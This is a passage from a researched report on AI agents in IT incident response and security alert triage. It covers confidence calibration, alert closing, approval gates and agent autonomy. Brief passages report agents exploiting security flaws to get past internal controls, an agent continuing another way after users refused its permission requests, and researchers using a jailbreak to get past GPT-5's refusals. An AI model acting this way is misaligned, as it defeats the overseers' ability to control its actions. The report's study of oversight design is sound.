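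The kind of tool an agent uses may also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model either a search engine or a tool for running code, and looked only at questions it got wrong both with and without the tool. After training with search, its average confidence in wrong answers to one set of factual questions rose from 86% to 97%. After training with the code tool, its average confidence in wrong answers to competition mathematics fell from 97% to 87%. They attribute the difference to search returning noisy text, while running code gives a definite result. Searching logs is probably like searching the web in this respect, since a large system's logs nearly always contain something that fits the suspected cause.

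Developers can also train a model on how its work turned out. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent whose calibration error on simulated household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 after this training. The agent learned to recognise tasks it would fail, but found it harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what an engineer reading a diagnosis needs to do. The training also requires many tasks with known outcomes, which most operations teams don't have.

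A simpler approach is to put rules about confidence in the prompt. The prompt in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reserves figures of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports, and tells the model to ignore how persuasive the arguments sound. These instructions are sensible, but a team would still have to compare the figures with outcomes. Senja and colleagues stopped asking the model for a confidence score in ARGUS, their Kubernetes assistant, after finding that the score was poorly calibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario.

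### Repeating the investigation

Another method is to run the model several times on the same problem and use the fraction of runs that agree as the confidence figure. This assumes that a model that is guessing will give different answers from run to run.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer repeatedly. It used 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run of the experiment. Agreement was only weakly related to correctness. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the multiple-choice science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often but was about as accurate. On a subset of 50 science questions, Ding also asked GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence, and neither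 stated confidence nor agreement was clearly better at indicating whether an answer was right. GPT-4.1 is an old model now, but any model could fail this way because a model that has learned a mistake will repeat it.

In Palcuie's example from operations, Claude kept wrongly blaming extra demand when a cache was lost, and ten parallel runs would probably have agreed on the same wrong cause.

Disagreement between runs is more useful, because it shows the engineer that at least some of them are wrong. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports results from repeated runs on simulated reliability incidents. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the cause in at least one run for 89% of scenarios, in most runs for 74%, and in every run for only 51%. An engineer who sees a single run can't tell whether further runs would give the same diagnosis.

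Repetition also uses a lot of resources because each run of the assistant is a full investigation, and its queries add load to monitoring systems that may already be overloaded. Diagnoses are free text, so comparing them also requires a way to decide whether "memory exhaustion in payment" and "faulty 14:00 release" count as the same answer.

### Comparing with past incidents

An early attempt to solve this problem for cloud operations came from researchers mostly at Microsoft. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, treated the diagnosing model as a sealed box and used GPT-4 to judge its output. They had about 98,000 past incidents with recorded causes. For each new incident, the method worked as follows:

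1. A search found the most similar past incidents, about 15 on average.
2. GPT-4 wrote several short analyses of whether these gave enough evidence to judge the new incident, then answered yes or no many times. The fraction of yes answers became the first score.
3. GPT-4 compared the proposed cause with the past incidents and rated it, which gave the second score.
4. The researchers used 2,000 other incidents to work out how often diagnoses with each combination of scores were right, and converted the scores into a confidence figure.

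On 3,000 test incidents, the calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.08, depending on which model made the diagnosis. Using only the second score, without any fitting, gave errors of 0.26 to 0.46. Fitting that score reduced the errors to 0.16 to 0.22, which is still higher than 0.05 to 0.08, so asking first whether there was enough evidence also helped.

The low calibration error is weak evidence that the method separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. GPT-4's diagnoses were right 43% of the time, so giving every diagnosis a confidence of 43% would also have produced a very small error. Human raters found 86% of the diagnoses in the top confidence band clearly similar to the real cause, which is better evidence and suggests that the method did separate them. But for the main results, GPT-4 also graded the diagnoses by comparing them with the engineers' records, so any weakness in GPT-4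 could have affected both the confidence figures and the grades.

Past incidents can also mislead a model. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026), a small model diagnosed incidents in a banking system after reading a worked example from another incident. When the same component was at fault in both, its first answer was right 56% of the time, compared with 16% without the example. Hiding the component names in the example lowered accuracy to 21%, so most of the gain came from copying the name. When the causes differed, 44% of the model's answers repeated the example's cause. A method that rates a diagnosis by its resemblance to past cases could give these copied answers a high rating, and a wrong diagnosis saved among those cases could later raise confidence in another wrong one.

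In *Diviner*, a paper on Meta's diagnostic agent, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend using past incidents only to suggest explanations and ways to test them. In their experience, the useful checks carried over between similar incidents, but the affected service and the recent changes did not. For example, if a cache caused the last slow checkout, an assistant should check memory again, but the earlier case shouldn't raise its confidence in that explanation until it has checked.

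### Asking several models

If models from different companies made independent mistakes, agreement between them would be strong evidence. In practice they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Kohli then measured the average correlation between their errors, *φ*, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

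effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*).

The nine models' errors were correlated (*φ* = 0.39), so together they counted for only about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

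Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models and found that combining them rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers. On open-ended mathematics, every model was wrong about twice as often as a statistical model of their shared errors predicted, and no vote can pick the right answer in those cases.

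Agreement can still be informative, since 91% is well above 72%, but how informative it is depends on the question. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict the success of each programming task beforehand, all three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. After the models had looked for bugs in a proposed fix, they agreed on just 44% of tasks, but 38% of the agreements were right. A panel diagnosing an incident has a further problem, because its members read the same graphs and may all mistake retries for a rush of shoppers.

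### Rules over the investigation

ARGUS's confidence label depends on the fraction of the model's queries that succeeded during the investigation and on how many of three background sources (runbooks, past incidents and notes on subsystems) contributed something to the prompt.

| Queries that succeeded | Background sources | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All | Two or three | Very High |
| All | None or one | High |
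| At least 60%, but not all | At least one | High |
| At least 60%, but not all | None | Medium |
| Some, but under 60% | At least one | Medium |
| Some, but under 60% | None | Low |
| None | At least one | Low |
| None | None | Very Low |

The rule gives the same label for the same investigation, and an engineer can see where the label came from. But it measures how smoothly the search went, and neither number depends on the diagnosis. Background sources count if they match the alert, even if they point to a different cause. All three sources matched in nine of the ten test faults, so in practice the label mostly showed whether any query had failed.

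Applying the rule to the published results gives seven "Very High" labels and three "High" ones. All three "High" diagnoses were fully correct, but only five of the seven "Very High" ones were. In the other two cases, every query had succeeded (20 in one, six in the other). The six-query diagnosis missed a reference to the program's configuration. Ten cases are too few to show that the label is generally misleading, but they show that a complete search can still end in a flawed diagnosis.

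An assistant can also get a high label by searching too little. ARGUS made only two queries for one of the faults, and both succeeded. It also had no tool for looking into Amazon's cloud, so it could not have any failed queries there. In the payment incident, an assistant that examined only the checkout service could blame checkout and still get "Very High".

The label could measure completeness better if it depended on the evidence that each kind of alert requires. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends recording whether each check produced usable evidence, found nothing, lacked the necessary instruments or permission, or failed. An empty error log would then not count as a sign of health if the log collector had stopped.

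After a complete search, the model still has to interpret what it found. Wang and colleagues describe agents that retrieved useful evidence and then misread it or gave it too little weight. Meta's agent scored 80% on average for supporting its claims with evidence, but it named the exact cause in only 45% of the cases that Ghosh and colleagues scored. ARGUS's "confidence" label would be more accurate if it were called "search completeness".

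Rules work better when they connect particular evidence to a particular fault. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which finds faulty cables and switches in the networks of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. An older system added up weighted warning signs and reported the component with the highest total as the cause. But some component in a large network is always faulty, so the system reported one even when the network had not caused the incident. Its false positive rate was between 18% and 22%.

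CoreSec gives each source of data a role instead of a weight. To diagnose a faulty cable between a server and its switch, for example, it needs a recent reading of whether the server still detects a connection. Certain network timeouts are enough by themselves for this diagnosis. Some other signs must agree with the diagnosis, and others only support it. If no rule has enough evidence, CoreSec gives no answer.

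Gaikwad and Pandey report that CoreSec's false positives fell below 1% over three years and more than 700,000 incidents. The share of incidents it left without an answer fell from 10% to 1.5%. These figures come from the system's own developers. CoreSec also chooses among only five kinds of component, whose failures engineers had studied for years. A team could write similar rules for its common alerts, but not for a new bug in its own software.

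### Guessing instead of declining

A language model can also decline to answer, but its training may discourage this. Ghosh and colleagues point out that training and tests often reward accuracy alone, so a model may earn credit for guessing but none for saying it doesn't know.

One way to measure guessing is to count how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. Two equally accurate models can have very different rates. Suppose each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one gives wrong answers to 20 of the other 40 and declines the rest, its rate is 50%. If the second gives only four wrong answers, its rate is 10%. The second would be safer for an engineer who believes whatever the assistant reports.

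Teams can test this behaviour in their own assistant by replaying an old incident with the decisive log removed and checking whether the assistant writes "Unknown" or invents a cause.

### Why calibration is hard in operations

Most of these methods need diagnoses that someone has confirmed as right or wrong, and such records are scarce. Ghosh and colleagues explain that postmortems mix what responders knew at the time with what they learned later, that old monitoring data expires, and that some incidents never get a definite cause. Scoring free-text answers is also laborious. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had models judge whether short log extracts were abnormal and write a likely cause, but scored only the yes-or-no judgements. Even on this simpler task, two standard corrections for a model's bias towards one answer gave no consistent improvement.

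The 100 confirmed diagnoses in the worked case would be a good record for many teams, but they leave the accuracy figures in the table quite uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy is about 56% to 81% for diagnoses marked 90%, and about 34% to 74% for those marked 50%. The team could conclude that 90% was too high, but it couldn't be sure that diagnoses marked 90% were more reliable than those marked 50%.

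When an incident has several causes, it can be unclear what counts as a correct diagnosis. In the payment incident, an assistant that blamed the retry setting would have found something worth fixing but missed the release. Meta's agent named the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. If it had marked every diagnosis "60%", it would have been perfectly calibrated for giving a useful direction but 15 points overconfident for naming the exact cause. A confidence figure needs to refer to a clear claim, such as "the fault is in the payment service" or "undoing the 14:00 release will end the incident".

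Systems also change, so a correction based on spring's incidents may be wrong by autumn if the team has rebuilt its checkout service or switched to a new model. Older results become less relevant while the team collects more data.

Feedback from engineers is biased too, because a team usually finds out whether a suggestion was right only if it accepts it. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions. Engineers accept 60, of which 48 are right, and reject 40, of which 12 are right. The assistant's true accuracy is 60%, but its accuracy among the accepted suggestions is 80%. Even that figure may be too high, since a fix such as adding servers can relieve the symptoms of a problem that the assistant misdiagnosed. To get a fair estimate, the team has to investigate a random sample of the rejected suggestions as well, and check whether each diagnosis was right separately from whether the alert cleared.

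### What people do with a confidence display

Good confidence figures help only if they lead people to accept more correct suggestions and reject more wrong ones. Higher trust isn't enough, because people may also trust wrong suggestions more.

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation about a security alert. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security. Each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation:

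- A *confidence display* showed the likelihood as a bar or shading on a continuous scale.
- A *written reason* gave two or three sentences leading from an observation to a conclusion.
- A *counterfactual* stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as a sender's address not being on a list of known threats. Some had sliders for trying other values.
- A *hybrid* showed the confidence bar and let people open a written reason beneath it.

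| | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

People made the fewest correct decisions when they saw only a confidence display, and 42% of them said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. The hybrid did significantly better than the confidence display or the written reason alone, but not significantly better than the counterfactual, which people found more demanding. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

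The experiment shows that the form of an explanation can affect decisions, but not that any of the four forms is better than no explanation, because everyone always saw one. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong, or how well people did on those alerts. If the AI was usually right, a display that made people agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy even if they had become worse at catching its mistakes. The "trust calibration" score does not rule this out, because it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, and nobody compared the answers with the system's accuracy. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

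Other experiments suggest that more information does not reliably help people catch errors. Notes pointing to contrary data hardly helped the nursing students when the AI's prediction was misleading, and seeing GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers did not help people catch its mistakes. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial who saw the agent's verdicts all read the same statement of its accuracy, so the statement's effect is unknown.

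Verbal labels such as "High" have even less evidence behind them. Of the six engineers who reviewed ARGUS's briefs, two found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One warned that if a high label appears too early, "we guide the team into the wrong direction." Several proposed that missing evidence could lower the label, but nothing could raise it above what the evidence supports. Rajhans likewise advises against labels such as "High Risk" and "Low Risk" because they lead people to decide too soon. The experiment can't support that advice because its displays deliberately avoided such labels.

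A team that wants to show confidence now could use its own record of the assistant's past diagnoses instead of a model's estimate. For the payment incident, the assistant might name the 14:00 release as the likely cause and add that engineers had confirmed 14 of its last 20 diagnoses of this type. It could then give the main alternative, a rush of shoppers, and suggest that the engineer check whether new orders have risen or only the calls per order, which would distinguish the two causes.

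Nobody appears to have tested such a display on operators. A useful test would include some deliberately wrong diagnoses and a group that sees no confidence information, and would count separately how often people accept wrong suggestions and how often they reject right ones.

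## What an assistant may close or change without a person

An assistant's mistakes are most dangerous when they take effect without a person's approval, as when the assistant closes an alert that no operator will open or changes a running system on its own. A wrong change often causes trouble that people notice quickly, but a wrongly closed alert may leave no sign until an attacker has done damage.

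### Closing alerts

How many attacks an assistant misses depends heavily on how it investigates. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a test on 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording of a network under attack. The attack caused 225 of the alerts. Agents using GPT-4.1, an old model, started from each alert and searched the logs for evidence. Of the five common ways of organising the investigation that were tested, even the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

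Many of the missed attacks followed empty searches. The best agent closed 80% of the attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 28% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Asking an agent to review its own answer introduced more errors than it fixed. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

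The researchers then built AIDA, in which one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second argues against that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA can close an alert only after finding evidence of a harmless cause or searching thoroughly enough, so an empty result alone is not sufficient. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier methods. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

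The stricter standard for closing an alert, which the first agent also followed, is a more likely explanation for the lower miss rate than the debate between the agents. AIDA would have missed the same seven attack alerts without the debate. The deciding agent overruled the first one on 31 alerts, and each time it closed a harmless alert that the first agent would have escalated.

The test was also easier than the 40.4% figure suggests. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Simply escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts (2.2%) and raised no false alarms. AIDA caught just one of those five. It did better on a second recording with more varied attacks, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts. With so few cases, though, the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%.

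Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave models 135 alerts along with the relevant stretch of network traffic, so the models didn't have to search a whole company's logs.

| Model | Real alerts recognised (of 55) | False alerts recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

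GPT-5 missed 5.5% of the real alerts, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 15%. The models did much worse at full investigations, where they had to work out how an attacker got in and what the attacker did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the 11 models tested, answered every question correctly in only eight of 25 cases. Newer models may do better on both tasks.

Policy-violation errors from GPT-5 also stopped some of the work until Jajodia and colleagues used a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. A team that lets an assistant close alerts should make sure that any alert the assistant refuses to handle goes to a person.

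### Checking what the assistant closed

Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are real. At a miss rate of 40.4%, analysts would never see about 40 of the real alerts each day. At AIDA's 3.1%, they would miss about three. AIDA also wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts in its test, or 1.2%. At AIDA's rates, the analysts would receive about 97 real alerts and 116 harmless ones instead of 10,000. That would be a large improvement, but the team needs to know whether the rates hold for its own alerts.

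The obvious check is to examine a random sample of what the assistant closed. Suppose it closed 9,000 alerts, and analysts open 300 of them and find nothing. If a fraction *r* of the closed alerts were real, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰.

This is about 5% when *r* is 1%, so the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 90 of the 9,000 were real. Since only 100 real alerts arrived that day, the assistant could have missed most of them. An assistant that missed 40 real alerts would still pass this check about a quarter of the time. Analysts would have to open about 5,700 of the 9,000 to show with the same confidence that fewer than three were real.

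If analysts open 300 closed alerts every day for a month and never find a real one, they can combine the samples to put the upper limit on real alerts closed by mistake at about three a day. This estimate holds only if neither the assistant nor the attackers changed during the month. At one minute per alert, the checking takes five hours a day.

A team can also sample more of the closed alerts where mistakes are likely. Across the five methods in the GPT-4.1 test, about 18% of the alerts that agents closed after finding no records were real attacks, roughly twice the share among the other closed alerts.

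Measuring the miss rate by planting alerts that the team knows are real takes less work than reviewing a random sample of closed alerts. Analysts who open 300 randomly chosen closed alerts spend nearly all their time confirming that harmless alerts are harmless. Every planted alert helps to measure the miss rate, and nobody has to investigate it afterwards. If the assistant closes three of 100 planted alerts, its miss rate on such cases is about 3%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 8.5%. A miss rate of 40% would be obvious after 20 cases.

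Planted alerts only measure how well the assistant handles attacks like the ones the team chose. An intruder who uses a new method, or who has learned what the assistant tends to close, may get past it far more often. The planted alerts also need realistic traces in the logs, because otherwise the assistant will find nothing and the test will be unfair. They don't show how many real attacks the team faces, so they can't show how many the assistant missed.

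A small random sample is therefore still worth reviewing, because it can reveal an attack that nobody thought to plant. Reviewers should not see the assistant's verdict, because analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed far more attacks after reading a verdict of "harmless".

### When to act without waiting

An assistant that can change systems may save valuable time by acting before anyone has approved the change. Let *p* be the chance that its proposed action is right, *C* the cost of a wrong action, and *D* the cost of the delay while a person decides. Acting immediately costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and waiting costs *D*. The assistant should act without waiting only if

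(1 − *p*) × *C* < *D*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *D*/*C*.

Suppose the shop in the payment incident loses $200 a minute and an engineer needs ten minutes to wake up and read the evidence, so the delay costs $2,000. If a rollback could leave the old release unable to read stored payments, a mistake might cost $50,000, and the assistant would need to be 96% sure before acting alone. If a mistaken restart costs $5,000, the assistant would need to be only 60% sure.

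This calculation assumes that the engineer would make the right choice and that the delay costs the same whether or not the assistant is right. The second assumption is reasonable in an outage, because customers leave either way, but not for an action such as isolating a laptop that might be infected, because waiting costs nothing if the laptop is clean. The condition then becomes (1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *D*. The threshold for a $50,000 mistake hardly changes, but the threshold for a $5,000 mistake rises from 60% to 71%.

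Overconfidence can make the rule expensive. Suppose the assistant states 97% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. The rule would allow the $50,000 action because the expected loss appears to be $1,500, but the real expected loss is $10,000, five times the cost of waiting. The same overconfidence does no harm with the $5,000 action, because its real expected loss of $1,000 is still less than the cost of waiting. The confidence figure also has to refer to the action, not just the diagnosis.

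A team could rely on the assistant's record instead of its stated confidence. To be 95% confident that an action is right at least 96% of the time, the team would need to see about 74 successes in a row. A 60% threshold would require six. Actions that can cause $50,000 of damage are usually rare, so the system may change before the team has seen enough of them. The team will often find it easier to reduce the cost of a mistake than to prove that mistakes are rare.

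### Making mistakes cheaper

A team can start by letting the assistant take only reversible actions on its own, such as disconnecting a laptop from the network. This rules out emailing customers, since engineers can't recall the email. Some actions are only partly reversible. Restarting a program, for example, clears its memory, which might have held the only evidence of an intruder.

Restricting an assistant's permissions limits the damage it can do, even when it is completely wrong. If it can restart the payment service but has no access to the payment database, it can't delete the database. Refusing individual requests is a weaker protection. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, one participant refused several requests and then watched the agent continue with another approach. They couldn't tell whether it still stayed within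 the limit they had tried to set.

In a *staged release*, the assistant changes a few servers first and the rest only if those stay healthy. If it starts with 5% of the servers and the harm is proportional to the number changed, a $50,000 mistake becomes a $2,500 one, and the required confidence falls from 96% to 20%. But the harm isn't always proportional, because one server can corrupt a database that all of them share. The outage also continues on the other 95% while the assistant waits.

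Automatic undo reverses a change if the system's health worsens within a set time. It needs a measurement that reflects what customers experience because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a command can succeed without the service recovering. Automatic undo also misses slow failures, such as memory filling up again after a restart.

### Evidence from systems that make changes

There is little research on language-model agents that repair live services. Zhao and colleagues classified 22 systems by the most authority each exercised in its evaluation. Fourteen were advisers, which summarised information or made recommendations to a person. Six were read-only investigators that chose their own queries. Only two, Nissist and STRATUS, made changes themselves. None of the 22 was evaluated carrying out actions that a person had approved first, although Google uses that arrangement for critical operations.

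Nissist follows written troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps that its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers. Its evaluation involved 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS, which was tested on benchmarks, undoes changes that would leave the system worse off. It can guarantee this only if nobody else is changing the system, the undo restores the earlier state, and the risk of each step is limited. The first condition often fails in a serious incident, when several people may be trying fixes at once.

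Neither evaluation measured whether the system shortened real outages or how often it caused new ones. The audit found such evidence only for Narya, which uses older prediction methods to protect virtual machines before they fail. Its developers compared outcomes in production over 15 months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to Narya's narrow range of actions.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated automatic and human responses to attacks on a large company. Containment means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by isolating a computer.

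| | Automatic containment | A person reviews every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 6 | 76 |

Automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster, but it stopped only about half as many attacks. The 17 attacks it contained may have been the more obvious ones, which could explain part of the difference in speed. Two of its 16 actions a day affected harmless activity that resembled an attack. At that error rate, under the rule for isolating a laptop, acting immediately is better only if a wrong containment does less than seven times as much harm as the delay.

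Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. If a team let the agent handle those cases, people would still have to do most of the 76 daily reviews.

#### Google's safeguards

In an account published by Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the company's agents cannot run repair commands directly. An agent sends a request to a separate control system, which first simulates the change in a *dry run*, confirms that there is an open incident to justify it, and checks whether another action is already in progress. Agents have their own identities, receive only the permissions they need for a task, and are limited in how fast they can act.

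The control system also estimates the risk under current conditions. Moving traffic away from one group of servers may be safe at a quiet hour but dangerous when the region is busiest. If the risk looks high, the system requires human approval before an agent can carry out an action it had requested to take on its own. A "Red Button" lets engineers pause every agent's actions, block new ones, or withdraw permission to act alone across the whole company.

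New agents start by proposing fixes that a person must approve. They may act alone only on a specific kind of incident, and only after their proposals have consistently matched engineer-verified fixes over a sustained period. Scoring is strict, so an agent that recommends a rollback gets credit only if it names the exact program and version. This is a good way to collect evidence before giving an agent write access, but it doesn't show how much harm the wrong answers would have done.

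Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but they don't say how often its actions were wrong. The improvements they report come from tools that help people decide. Suggesting a likely cause reduced the average time to relieve an incident by 10%, and dashboards built for each incident reduced it by about 44% where they were available.

### When an approval gate becomes one more alert

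An approval request, like an alert, interrupts someone who must spot a rare problem among many harmless cases. Most measurements come from coding agents, which request permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

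Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A test in which Anthropic showed people dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax reports that people blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and that the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify making automatic review the default. But the decline within a session is what one would expect from *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

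*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared two ways of controlling an agent. One group reviewed actions as the agent proposed them, and approved 40.3% of those that went beyond its task. The other group wrote rules in advance and saw requests only for actions that the rules left open. In the initial randomised sample of 94 people, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that reviewed actions. Written rules can therefore reduce the number of requests people have to answer but also protect them less.

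Approval rates also rise over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, but they may also have learned which code was safe, or the agents may have improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

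#### What a weak gate is worth

The rule for acting without waiting assumed that the person always catches a wrong action. If they catch only a fraction *c* of wrong actions, the gate is worth the delay when

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *C* > *D*.

If a mistake costs $50,000 and waiting for a reviewer costs $2,000, a reviewer who catches every mistake is worth waiting for when the agent is wrong more than 4% of the time. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of mistakes, the wait is worth it only when the agent is wrong more than 29% of the time.

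Suppose the agent is wrong 20% of the time. The average loss is $10,000 with no gate and $2,000 with a perfect reviewer, all of it from delay. With the weak reviewer, the average loss is $10,640, of which $8,640 comes from mistakes that get through and $2,000 from delay. This gate is worse than none, and the team may also feel safe because a person approves everything. But removing the gate would save only $640, so the team needs to improve the review or take away the agent's permission to perform the action.

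An on-call engineer who gets two requests a week may well do better than someone who answers 50 in an afternoon, but they may also be half asleep and under pressure to end an outage. The figures from coding agents are therefore a reason for caution, but they can't be used as an estimate for incident response.

#### Fewer and clearer requests

A team can reduce the number of approval requests by sorting actions beforehand. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks some dangerous actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. In the payment incident, such a gate might block the deletion of payment records, allow the agent to read logs and send a proposed rollback to the engineer for approval.

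The request must also show what will happen if the person approves it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions went through without a prompt, often because users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. It might, for example, show a short command that looked routine but could run any code hidden in a file. "Restart the payment service" is also uninformative if it omits that 400 payments are in progress. It would be more useful to include the result of a dry run.

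People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but approve nearly all of its individual requests. Some of those users may reject a plan because they want a different design. Still, an engineer can probably judge a single request better than ten separate commands if the request gives the cause, the fix, its expected effect and how to undo it.

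Another way to avoid constant approval requests is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which an agent's mistakes can't affect anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure access for each new capability. A sandbox is useful for testing a repair, but the repair still has to reach the live service.

A team can test an approval gate by occasionally inserting a request that operators should refuse, with the action disabled in case they approve it. If operators usually approve these requests, they are treating the gate like the alerts they dismiss without reading.

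### Whether agents should take the first call

Some engineers think that agents should respond to alerts before any person does. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that because human attention is scarce, companies set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers for minor problems. An agent can handle far more alerts than a person, so it could investigate thousands of weak signals, fix what it can and page a person only for something new. It would usually finish by proposing a code change, with evidence, for an engineer to accept or reject. Tane is building a company based on this idea.

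Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, says in DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) that he would put an AI agent on call today but would not have six months earlier. Dhandala, who also sells tools for this work, describes an arrangement in which the agent investigates a failure while the engineer sleeps, writes a fix, and then wakes the engineer to review it. He would let an agent release its own fixes in a test environment but not in production.

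Anthropic uses Claude as the first responder when the systems that test and release its code fail. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The most common fix is a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews and releases. The engineer who built this first-responder system also runs a separate agent that uses his permissions to gradually turn new features on or off. Google prohibits agents from using their developers' standing permissions, because a single bad instruction could then take down services worldwide.

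Because real incidents are rare, Tane's proposal to monitor many more signals could mostly add false escalations. If a team goes from 10,000 alerts a day to 100,000 by adding harmless signals, an agent with AIDA's error rate would wrongly escalate about 1,170 a day instead of 116. People would still have to read these, even if the agent can easily handle the extra signals.

Beth Adele Long favours read-only access for AI agents during incidents and doubts that write access can be both useful and safe. In Salter's interview, she argues that responders already struggle to understand an incident, and would also have to undo any strange change an AI had quickly made. She thinks AI could help responders understand a long incident, or alert the incident commander to people who have worked too long and need a break.

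In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) replies to Tane. He expects agents to resolve many incidents, but worries about a complex one in which they try several fixes and make the problem worse before a person joins. People would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. He also points to an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal controls, something few colleagues would do to finish a task.

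Much of this disagreement depends on whether an agent will stop in time. Tane's plan requires the agent to recognise a problem it can't solve. There is some evidence against relying on this, since Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude's confidence partway through a programming task fell no more on tasks it went on to fail than on those it completed successfully.

A fixed limit would be safer. For example, an agent could have one attempt at a repair. If the service has not recovered after ten minutes, the agent would lose its write access and page an engineer with a list of everything it changed. This would not prevent the first mistake, but it would prevent the series of failed repairs that Hochstein describes. Google's AI Operator, by contrast, can investigate again and try another fix if the first one fails.

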